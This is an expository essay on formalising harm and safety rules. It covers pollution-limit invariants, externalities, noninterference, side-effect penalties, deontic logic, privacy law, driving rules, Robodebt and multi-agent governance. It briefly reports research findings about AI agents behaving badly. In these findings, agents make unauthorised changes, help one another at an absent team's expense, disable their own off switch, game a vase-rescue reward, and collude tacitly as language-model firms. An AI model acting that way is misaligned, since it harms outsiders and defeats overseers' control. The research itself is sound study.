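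A word has positive "semantic entropy" when people attach more than one meaning to it. If three quarters of the plant's neighbours count a bad smell as harm and the rest do not, the semantic entropy is about 0.81 bits. Young also conjectures that in such cases no formal system can guarantee agreement with the truth about harm, no agent can fully trust its own criteria, and no finite amount of learning can capture the whole meaning.

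The supporting arguments are informal. The argument for the first conjecture infers a gap between specification and truth from positive entropy alone, and the coin toss shows that this inference is mistaken. The premise that people disagree about harm is much stronger, as the tipping example suggests. But if they disagree at that level, there may be no single correct classification O for a specification to miss. The practical conclusion that any general specification of harm will get some cases wrong is very plausible, but it rests on a long record of counterexamples and has not been proved.

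### Rules that are sufficient without being complete

A complete rule would allow every harmless action and no harmful ones. A safety proof only has to show that every allowed action is harmless. Suppose the river's records justify assuming that its flow never falls below 200 million litres a day. If nobody upstream releases the pollutant, a limit of 40 kg a day keeps the concentration at or below 0.2 mg per litre every day. This rule is sufficient to prevent lethal concentrations but far from complete, because in normal flow the plant could release 200 kg without killing any fish. With a reliable flow gauge, the limit could be 0.2F kg, where F is the day's flow in millions of litres, which would recover most of the lost output.

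Young's inequality would not rule out such limits even if it were true. The paper proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety and describes systems with lower values as more dangerous. A controller that never opens its valve poisons no fish, but it scores zero, the worst possible value, because a rule that forbids every release carries no information about which releases are harmful.

The aircraft separation rule is also sufficient without being complete. It is close to what Bradley advises, because it replaces harm with a better-behaved notion.

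A rule sufficient to prevent harm in general would have to forbid everything that people might reasonably call harm, which may leave no permitted action. In medical triage, for example, treating one patient can make another wait, and refusing to act harms anyone who was entitled to care. Sufficient rules work best for a named harm with a known threshold, in a system that can stop safely.

Young calls for systems that can operate safely with incomplete specifications, rather than concluding that safety is impossible. The follow-up proposes hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, which would work like a circuit breaker whatever the software did. This proposal is so far only a concept. Such limits need no definition of harm, but someone still has to establish what force injures a child or a frail adult. They also address only some kinds of injury, since a robot arm that stays within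 them can still hand a patient the wrong drug.

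## Externalities: effects on people and systems outside the model

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the activity that causes it. If the plant kills the fish, the anglers downstream bear a cost, even though they don't work for the plant or buy from it. The economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was the damage that sparks from railway engines did to nearby woods. He proposed taxing activities that impose costs on others and subsidising those that benefit them.

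Ronald Coase objected in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that such conflicts have two sides, because protecting the anglers imposes a cost on the plant. Suppose the dead fish would cost the anglers $5,000 and a filter would cost the plant $3,000. If the anglers have a right to a clean river, the plant buys the filter. If the plant has a right to discharge, the anglers can pay it $4,000 to install one, and both sides gain. The filter is installed in both cases, so the law affects only who pays, if the rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Coase stressed that bargaining usually costs something, and thousands of anglers could hardly negotiate such a deal.

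An externality can be a benefit, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. Not every harm is an externality. For example, a plant worker's burn is not one if the worker's contract covers that risk. A side effect is a change that a task did not require, whoever it affects. A cleaning robot that breaks its owner's vase causes a side effect but not an externality, because the owner chose to use the robot.

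Who counts as an outsider depends on the activity being considered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a vendor as an outsider when an AI agent places an order, because the vendor had no part in deciding to delegate the purchase. But the vendor is a party to the sale. People can also overlook outsiders entirely. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) points out that Alice and Bob may agree that a program is safe because neither notices any effect, while it harms Eve. If Alice and Bob write the specification, a proof that the program meets it does not show that the program is safe for Eve.

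### People and periods the description leaves out

The discharge controller's only variable is the recorded total s, so none of its invariants can cover the neighbours who dislike the smell.

In software, a specification can miss effects on outsiders because it covers only the result the user wanted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with the changes the model made. For example, a model asked to move a meeting might also send unrequested invitations to people at other companies.

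The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those runs included an unauthorised change. Many of the requests behind that figure were ambiguous, so the model should have asked a question before acting. The study set no goal for these ambiguous tasks, so every run on them counted as successful. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

"The agent makes only authorised changes" is a safety property that a program can check on every run. But it measures permission, not harm, as *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) acknowledges. An authorised email can still ruin someone's reputation. Agents can also harm outsiders by helping one another. In the study's tasks designed to test this, 43.7% of the favours that agents completed harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

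A description also covers a limited period, one day in the controller's case, and damage can come later. Suppose 1% of each day's release settles on the riverbed. A plant that releases 100 kg a day deposits 1 kg a day, or 3,650 kg in ten years, without ever breaking its limit. If dredging stirs up a tenth of that deposit in one day, the concentration at normal flow reaches 0.365 mg per litre and the fish die.

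An invariant can cover this damage if the description includes the deposit, b. Suppose 0.1% of the deposit breaks down each day, so the next day's deposit is at most 0.999b + 1. If the riverbed starts clean, b ≤ 1,000 is then an invariant, because 0.999 × 1,000 + 1 = 1,000. Dredging a tenth of the deposit now stirs up at most 100 kg. That and the day's release give 0.2 mg per litre, which the fish survive. If the pollutant never breaks down, a plant that keeps releasing the same amount each day will eventually exceed any bound on b.

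### Three plants on one river

Now suppose that three identical plants discharge into the same river, each with its own controller and its own proof. The proofs establish s₁ ≤ 100, s₂ ≤ 100 and s₃ ≤ 100, which together imply only that

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 300.

At normal flow, the river can carry 200 kg a day before the concentration exceeds 0.2 mg per litre. On a day when all three plants release their full allowance, the concentration reaches 0.3 mg per litre and the fish die, even though the meters are accurate, the river is flowing normally and every proof is correct. The requirement depends on the plants' combined discharge, but each description includes only one plant's discharge, so checking each plant more carefully would not reveal the problem.

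Such sums also complicate definitions of harm. Under Richens and colleagues' comparison, with no release as the default, each of the three plants harmed the fish, because without its release the river would carry 200 kg and the fish would live. If a fourth plant also releases 100 kg, removing any single release leaves 300 kg and the fish still die. Under the same comparison, none of the four plants harmed the fish, even though there is more pollution.

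*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together when neither could reach it alone. For instance, suppose one agent can read customer records but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. The paper concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee about the combined system. This is true if each component's proof ignores the others, but the plants can obtain a guarantee by choosing their limits together.

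### Splitting the limit or sharing a ledger

The simplest fix is to divide the 200 kg in advance. If each of the three plants is limited to 66 kg, the total is at most 198 kg. A proof that one plant stays within its limit requires no information about the others. But concluding that the fish will live also requires assuming that the other two plants stay within their limits and that nobody builds a fourth. The split can also waste capacity, because a plant that closes for repairs leaves its 66 kg unused.

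Alternatively, the plants could share a ledger with a running total S, and each could open its valve only if S + r ≤ 200. This lets them use the full 200 kg, but every plant must record its releases in full, and none may reduce S during the day. Checking and updating the ledger must also be a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two plants could both read S = 150 and release 50 kg each, bringing the total to 250. Even if the ledger works perfectly, one plant could use the whole allowance just after midnight.

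Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove things about components that depend on one another in this way. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, and separately Cliff Jones, developed versions of it in the early 1980s. A claim has the form

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩,

which means that component M guarantees G as long as everything around it satisfies A. For the first plant, A is "the other plants follow the ledger's rules" and G is "this plant follows them too". The other two plants make the matching claims, so the argument looks circular.

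Induction removes the circularity. The day starts with S = 0 and no violations. A proof for each plant then shows that if every plant has followed the rules so far, that plant's next step will follow them too. No plant can be the first to break the rules, so none ever does. This works for safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite step, but it can fail for liveness properties. If two plants must each send a report once the other has sent one, both can wait forever without breaking a rule.

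If a new plant never joined the ledger, or a member gamed its meter as some carmakers gamed emissions tests, A would be false and the other plants' proofs would no longer imply that the fish live.

### Forbidding any effect on others

A stricter rule would forbid a system to affect outsiders at all, so that nobody has to list the effects that matter. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined such a rule for computer security in 1982 and called it noninterference. It divides users into a "high" group, who may handle secrets, and a "low" group, who may not. The high group does not interfere with the low group if nothing it does changes what the low group observes. For every sequence of actions w,

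out_L(w) = out_L(purge_H(w)),

where out_L is what the low users observe, and purge_H(w) is the same sequence with the high users' actions removed.

A single run cannot show whether a program satisfies noninterference. Suppose a program with access to someone's salary prints the number 7. The output leaks information if a different salary would have produced 8, but reveals nothing if the program would print 7 whatever the salary. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty, a term that Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced in 2008. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, whereas an ordinary property is a set of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty only if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets.

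Two runs are enough to reveal interference in a deterministic program. As with harm, a prover can compare two copies of the program, with the same public inputs but different secrets, and prove the invariant that their public outputs agree.

Noninterference is a demanding requirement, but it is usable for information flow. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved a form of it for the seL4 kernel, although their proof does not cover timing leaks. Some everyday programs cannot satisfy the strict definition. For example, a login screen that rejects a guess reveals that the password is something else. Designers of such programs have to specify exceptions.

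Noninterference would need so many exceptions in physical and economic life that little of the rule would remain. If the plant is "high" and everyone downstream is "low", a single gram of pollutant violates noninterference, so the plant must keep its valve shut. The rule would also forbid ordinary activities such as driving on a busy road, which slows other drivers, or opening a bakery that takes customers from an old one. It would even forbid beneficial effects, such as the beekeeper's bees pollinating the orchard.

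One could relax the rule to allow small effects, for example by letting the plant change the concentration downstream by at most 0.1 mg per litre. A plant that releases 100 kg at normal flow satisfies this rule. But three plants that each satisfy it can together still kill the fish.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, have tried to discourage side effects instead of forbidding them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

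r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the penalty's weight. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward is large enough, but it should walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, concerns what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be a number from 0 to 1 that describes how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. The penalty is the average loss over all states y:

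d(s; s′) = (1/|𝒮|) Σ max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)),

where |𝒮| is the number of states. If the world has 100 states and the agent has made 30 of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.3, provided that R records only whether a state is reachable. A simpler measure, which considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

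Choosing the baseline state s′ proved difficult. If s′ is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that people make. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt because eating it would have been irreversible. If s′ is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, the agent can be penalized for the result it was rewarded for achieving. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back to match the baseline, in which it breaks.

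Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems. The comparison must then include later effects, since a vase placed on a conveyor belt doesn't break immediately. Doing nothing is also sometimes a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

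In attainable utility preservation, the penalty concerns the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off.

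Turner and colleagues tested several methods on five small grid worlds, where an agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, rescue a vase and then let it break, or block a pallet unrelated to its task. Their main version of attainable utility preservation avoided all five side effects, even though its auxiliary goals were random. Relative reachability, with the older baseline of never having acted, failed the off-switch and vase tests. A version of attainable utility preservation without a model of the world also disabled the switch.

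These results come from worlds with a handful of squares, and calculating relative reachability exactly is impractical in much larger ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaced the Q-values with scores from separate evaluators and adjusted λ to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. Penalties can also keep agents from completing their tasks. When *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on a penalty with no reward for the task, the success rate fell to zero in every trial.

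For externalities, the main weakness of the original relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalties is that they measure what the agent could still do, not how its actions affect others. Poisoning a river and grinding a stone to dust both make some states unreachable, and relative reachability gives every lost state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from people. Attainable utility preservation can even penalise an industrial plant for cleaning the river if clean water would make new goals achievable.

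### Limits and prices

An agent with a penalty in its reward may still do the damage if the benefit outweighs the penalty, while a limit forbids the damage whatever the benefit. Suppose the three plants would each release 100 kg without a penalty or limit, and that avoiding a kilogram costs the first plant $2, the second $5 and the third $9. They must cut their total from 300 kg to 200 to protect the fish.

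If each plant cuts a third of its release, the total cost is about $533. Suppose instead that the regulator charges $3 per kilogram. The first plant finds it cheaper to stop releasing, which costs it $200, and the other two pay the charge and keep releasing. The river receives 200 kg, as before, for less than half the cost of the equal cuts. But if avoiding a kilogram really costs the first plant $4, all three plants pay the charge and keep releasing, and the fish die.

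Proving that the plants stay within a limit requires reasoning about what their controllers do, but proving that a price protects the fish also requires assumptions about the plants' costs and how their owners respond. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when costs are uncertain, a limit tends to work better than a price if damage rises steeply with each additional unit, and worse if damage rises slowly. Damage rises very steeply at a lethal threshold, so a limit is likely to work better there.

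Tradable permits combine the two. The regulator issues permits for 200 kg in total, and each plant may release only as much as its permits cover. Selling a permit moves it from one plant to another without changing the sum, so "the permits total 200 kg" is an invariant of the market. The first plant can sell its permits to the others, and nobody has to know its costs in advance.

Charging for actual damage also requires deciding whom to charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an externality can be internalised, meaning charged to those who cause it, only if someone can trace it to an actor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, studied robots that do no damage alone but may, for example, block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. In their method, a monitor calculates a penalty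 for the group and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it.

Under this method, four plants that each release 100 kg each pay a quarter of the penalty, which avoids the result that none of them did any harm. However, a constant in the formula keeps every share above zero. If the three original plants kill the fish and the fourth releases nothing, the fourth still pays about a seventh of the maximum penalty.

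### A simulation of charging for harm

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested a charge for externalities in a simulated population of agents that propose interactions to one another. Some agents are honest, while others are opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. For each interaction, the simulator estimates the probability p that it is beneficial from signals such as task progress and the amount of rework. The expected harm to the wider system is (1 − p)h, where h was 2 in this experiment. The simulator charges each of the two parties a fraction ρ of that harm.

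The researchers tried six values of ρ, with five runs at each. Toxicity, the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions, was 0.315 at every value. Total welfare was 262 when the agents paid nothing and fell to −67 when ρ was 1.

The charge could not have made these agents safer, because they follow fixed scripts regardless of their payoffs. Welfare falls by about 33 points for each 0.1 increase in ρ, and we would expect this linear decline if the charge changes only the accounting.

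The accounting also exaggerates the collapse. Since both parties pay for the harm, they pay for it twice at ρ = 1 and exactly once at ρ = 0.5, where welfare is still 97. The welfare figure also appears to include only the agents' own payoffs. If so, the starting figure of 262 leaves out the harm to everyone else, and 97 is the better estimate of the population's original welfare.

The simulation contains no outsiders whose losses could be measured. It represents harm to outsiders as a number calculated from p, which Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge they have not calibrated against human judgements.

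A limit can affect scripted agents even when a price does not, because the limit can stop them from interacting. In another scenario, the simulator temporarily froze agents whose toxicity exceeded a threshold. With a lenient threshold of 0.80, average toxicity was 0.327 and welfare was 147. A threshold of 0.35 lowered toxicity to 0.300 and welfare to 109. Tightening it further to 0.20 raised toxicity to 0.335 and lowered welfare to 38.

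Prices have done better in simulations where agents respond to them. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a learning agent could reach its goal quickly by polluting or take a cleaner detour. A simple subsidy led it to choose the detour more often, which reduced pollution and raised welfare. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) modelled a community that could farm and fish. A tax on social costs sustained both activities, but without it the economy collapsed into a single activity.

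Aiersilan and Savitt also report a companion experiment with an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions. With ρ at 1, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed threshold. An adaptive threshold can reject bad interactions directly, so the charge may account for little of the improvement.

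## Turning legal and social norms into checkable rules

If the plant's 100 kg limit came from a permit, it would be a norm, meaning a legal or social rule about what someone must, may or must not do. An invariant holds in every reachable state, whereas a norm stays in force after someone breaks it. Some legal duties, such as the duty to report a spill, apply only after a breach. A formal language for norms therefore has to describe both a duty and its breach without contradicting itself, which is hard to do.

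### Duties that arise from broken duties

Deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951, adds an operator O for "it is obligatory that". An act p is forbidden if O(¬p), and permitted if ¬O(¬p), meaning there is no duty to refrain from it. In the standard version, O(p) is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation where everyone does what they should. The actual world need not be ideal, so p can be false even when O(p) is true. The standard version also requires at least one ideal world to exist, so O(p) and O(¬p) cannot both be true.

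In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours. With g for "he goes to help" and t for "he tells them he is coming", it consists of four statements:

- O(g): he ought to go.
- O(g → t): it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
- ¬g → O(¬t): if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.
- ¬g: he does not go.

These statements are consistent in ordinary language, and none follows from the others, but in the logic they contradict one another. He goes in every ideal world and, if he goes, he tells the neighbours, so O(t). But he does not in fact go, so O(¬t). Rewriting "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them" as O(¬g → ¬t) removes the contradiction but makes the statement empty. Because he goes in every ideal world, O(¬g → t) holds too, and it requires him to announce a visit he will not make.

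The standard logic fails here because ideal worlds contain no information about what is second best. Later versions rank all worlds from better to worse and use a conditional obligation, O(q | p), which is true when q holds in the best worlds where p holds. O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g) are then consistent.

The clause "whenever the total exceeds 100 kg, the plant alerts the regulator" was vacuous as a specification about the recorded total, but it is a sensible fallback duty in a permit about the actual release, since meters drift and operators cheat.

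Engineers often avoid the operator O and write both duties as ordinary conditions on runs: the plant releases at most 100 kg, and if it releases more, it alerts the regulator within an hour. A checker should report a separate result for each condition, because a single verdict on whether both hold would be the same for a plant that exceeds the limit whether or not it alerts the regulator.

### Privacy law as conditions on messages

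Privacy law is one of the better examples of translating norms into logic. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Helen Nissenbaum, 2006) formalised parts of three American privacy laws covering medical records, banking and children's use of websites. It follows Nissenbaum's theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the context. For example, a nurse may share a patient's diagnosis with a doctor but not with the patient's employer.

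In their model, people and organisations have roles and send one another messages, each containing particular kinds of information about particular people. Temporal logic, which can refer to earlier and later points in a run, then expresses the norms. A simplified version of the rule for children's websites is

child(c) ∧ website(w) ∧ send(c, w, personal data) → ∃q [parent(q, c) ∧ (¬revoke(q, w) S consent(q, w))].

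The S stands for "since". The right-hand side requires that some parent q consented at an earlier time and has not revoked that consent since. This is a safety property, because any violation happens when the child's data reaches the website. A program can check it by recording which parents have consented and removing those who withdraw.

Barth and colleagues separated norms that permit a message from norms that restrict it. A message must satisfy at least one permission and every restriction. Some norms create duties for later, such as giving a parent a copy of the child's data on request. An action can therefore obey every rule at the time and still lead to duties that nobody can meet. The framework can also check for this, though that takes more computation.

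The formalism covers senders, recipients, roles and past messages, but not the reasons for a disclosure. American medical privacy law generally requires a hospital to limit a disclosure to the minimum necessary for its purpose. A log can show that the hospital sent an insurer a whole medical file, but not whether one page would have been enough. The formalism also represents information as facts about individuals, so it cannot easily represent a statistic about a whole ward.

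The translation worked as well as it did because the laws regulate discrete events that computers already record, and because they define many of the roles themselves. Driving law has neither advantage. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in Britain's Highway Code would still leave the rules imprecise, because they were written for people to interpret.

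### No vehicles in the park

Some imprecision in laws and norms would remain however carefully people wrote them. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most concepts we apply to the world have an "open texture". His example was a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. The word "cat" is not vague in everyday use, but nobody has decided whether it covers this creature, and nobody could decide all such cases in advance.

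The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in 1958, using the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that rules have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where a judge has to choose the answer rather than deduce it.

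In logic, a rule banning vehicles from a park is vehicle(x) → ¬enter(x), which is exact except for the word "vehicle". If a programmer defines a vehicle as anything that has a motor and weighs more than 50 kg, the rule excludes heavy electric wheelchairs and admits a light moped. The programmer can add exceptions for these, but the next invention may need another.

A rule can leave some cases to human judgment. The gate could open automatically for objects on a permitted list, stay shut for those on a forbidden list, and call a warden for everything else. A machine can check the invariant "Nothing enters unless it is on the permitted list or the warden has approved it", and proving it doesn't require defining "vehicle".

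The proof requires the gate to recognise when a case is doubtful. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same year, imagined veterans who want to mount a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, so the gate would refuse it without calling the warden. The doubt comes from the purpose of the rule, which the lists do not contain. A warden also needs time to decide, and a car moving at 30 metres per second does not allow it.

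### The safe following distance

Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, requires drivers to take reasonable care. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposes a formal interpretation of this duty called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to match human judgement, allow normal driving and be practical to verify. The paper rejects an idea close to the noninterference rule in computer security, that a careful driver never affects other road users, because a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic.

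RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* notes that this choice has attracted criticism. One of the model's five informal rules does go further, requiring a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another.

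The simplest formal rule concerns one car following another. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, while the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)).

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and B is the greatest braking assumed for the front car.

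Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 1-second response time, covering 31.5 m and reaching 33 m/s. The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56 m. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 33²/8, or about 136 m, to stop, so the initial gap must be at least 111 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 91 m, and the minimum gap falls to 66 m.

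Under this rule, a situation is dangerous when the gap to the car in front is less than d. The rear car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at a rate of at least b until the danger has passed or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following the rule never hits the car in front. The gap was safe just before the danger began, so the rear car has enough room to respond and brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used differential equations to verify the same-direction rule and a similar one for cars that meet head-on.

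The rules also avoid conflicting duties. Each nearby car puts an upper limit on how much the self-driving car may accelerate, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The proof holds for both values of b, so it gives no reason to prefer 66 m or 111 m. A car that keeps a 66 m gap may hit the car ahead if worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s². But if all cars are 5 m long and keep the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,520 cars an hour at 66 m and 930 at 111 m. Someone has to set the norm by deciding how much risk is acceptable for the extra traffic.

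One decision is not enough for all conditions either. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle follows the rules. For example, if the rear car reaches ice on which it can brake at only 2 m/s², the required gap increases from 66 m to about 248 m.

### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. It covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which means technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". But a presentation of the nearly final draft (IEEE, 2022) gives the limits as symbols. A car following another must assume that the car in front brakes at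 no more than β_max, but the draft gives no number for β_max.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) states that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) recommends methods for finding suitable values. Regulators had set few such values when the standard appeared. IEEE's presentation listed only two precedents, one of them a German rule that lets an automated car assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² in the formula increases the two gaps to 123 m and 77 m.

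One could instead measure how people drive. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) analysed almost three hours of drone recordings from a German university campus. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the front vehicle's hardest braking was about 2 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. The speed limit at the site was 50 km/h, and the recordings probably include no emergency stops. More data would improve the estimate but would not determine how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it.

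### Robodebt

A precise rule can still break the law. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt, a largely automated scheme, to recover what it believed were overpaid welfare benefits. The law based a person's benefit on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only income for longer periods, up to a year. The scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as evidence of what the person had earned.

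Suppose, with invented rates, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $7,800. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $150 a fortnight, so the scheme calculates a debt of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, even though she owes nothing.

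A programmer could prove that the code computes this formula correctly for every possible income, but the formula, used as the specification, contradicted the law. Open texture did not cause the conflict, since "income in a fortnight" is about as clear as legal terms get.

The scheme relied on recipients, rather than officials, to resolve doubtful cases. People who disputed a debt had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If a recipient did not respond, the averaged figure stood. The government later accepted that debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis. A court settlement covered about A$1.7 billion in such debts, raised against more than 400,000 people.

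The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation. Officials needed to act on that advice, and better analysis of the rule would have added little to it.

### Norms about what agents do together

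The following-distance rule can be applied to each car separately, but some norms cannot. When two robots meet in a corridor, for example, they pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. They collide if one keeps right and the other keeps left, even though neither robot's behaviour is wrong in itself.

Testing each robot against a standard partner may not reveal the problem, since both would get past a partner that simply stops. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi et al., 2026) proves this more generally. If developers test their agents against a regulator's published set of reference agents, without seeing one another's designs, passing does not guarantee that two agents are safe together. The paper also notes that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another.

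They call an agent "future-proof" if it is safe alongside the reference agents and any group of other agents that is itself safe with the reference agents. Adding reference agents makes it harder to be safe with all of them, but it can make more agents future-proof by ruling out others they would have to be safe with. In the corridor, adding a reference robot that keeps right excludes every robot that keeps left, so robots that keep right no longer have to be safe with those. The regulator has turned a convention into a test, and could have chosen left instead, as long as everyone made the same choice.

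Competition law has the opposite problem, because it forbids some kinds of coordination. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs $40 to make, and the price is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is their total output. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each makes 40 units, the price is $60, and each earns $800. If each cuts output to 30 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900. Either firm could gain in the short run by making more, so the arrangement lasts only if they expect retaliation or have an understanding.

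A firm that makes 30 units may be colluding, or its costs may have risen to $47.50, in which case 30 units is its best output against a rival that competes normally and makes 45. Its output is the same either way, so no rule about that output can distinguish the two cases. "Do not collude" concerns how the firms' decisions are related, including what each would have done if the other had acted differently.

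### An institution for AI agents

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents that behave acceptably alone can drift into collusion that tests of single agents miss. It proposes governing the group from outside with a "governance graph", a public list of the states an agent can be in, the evidence that moves an agent from one state to another, and the penalties attached.

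*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm was a language model that chose how much of each product to make. Earlier research had found that such firms tend to divide the market, each taking one product, even though nobody tells them to and they cannot communicate with each other.

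The rules use a fixed template. One rule obliges the firm to choose its quantities independently. Its condition is that a monitoring program detects evidence of collusion, and its "or else" clause moves the firm from "active" to "warning". Further violations lead to fines and then suspension, and good behaviour restores the firm's standing. The "or else" clause covers the case where a duty is broken, as in Chisholm's puzzle, but it assigns the next step to the institution instead of the offender.

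The deterrent works if pS ≥ Δ, where p is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δ is the gain from colluding. In the one-product example, each firm gains $100 per round from colluding. If collusion has a one-in-four chance of triggering a penalty, the penalty must cost at least $400.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using three models alone and in mixed pairs. Without rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. When the prompt included a written ban on collusion but no penalties, 44.4% did, a difference too small to be reliable. One model colluded more with the ban than without it. With the governance graph, severe collusion fell to 5.6%, and the improvement appeared in all six combinations of models.

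The firms still broke the rules often. The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. A program could prove that the institution never fines a firm without first warning it, because that property depends only on the graph. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such checks as future work. But the absence of collusion was a statistical result that nobody proved as an invariant.

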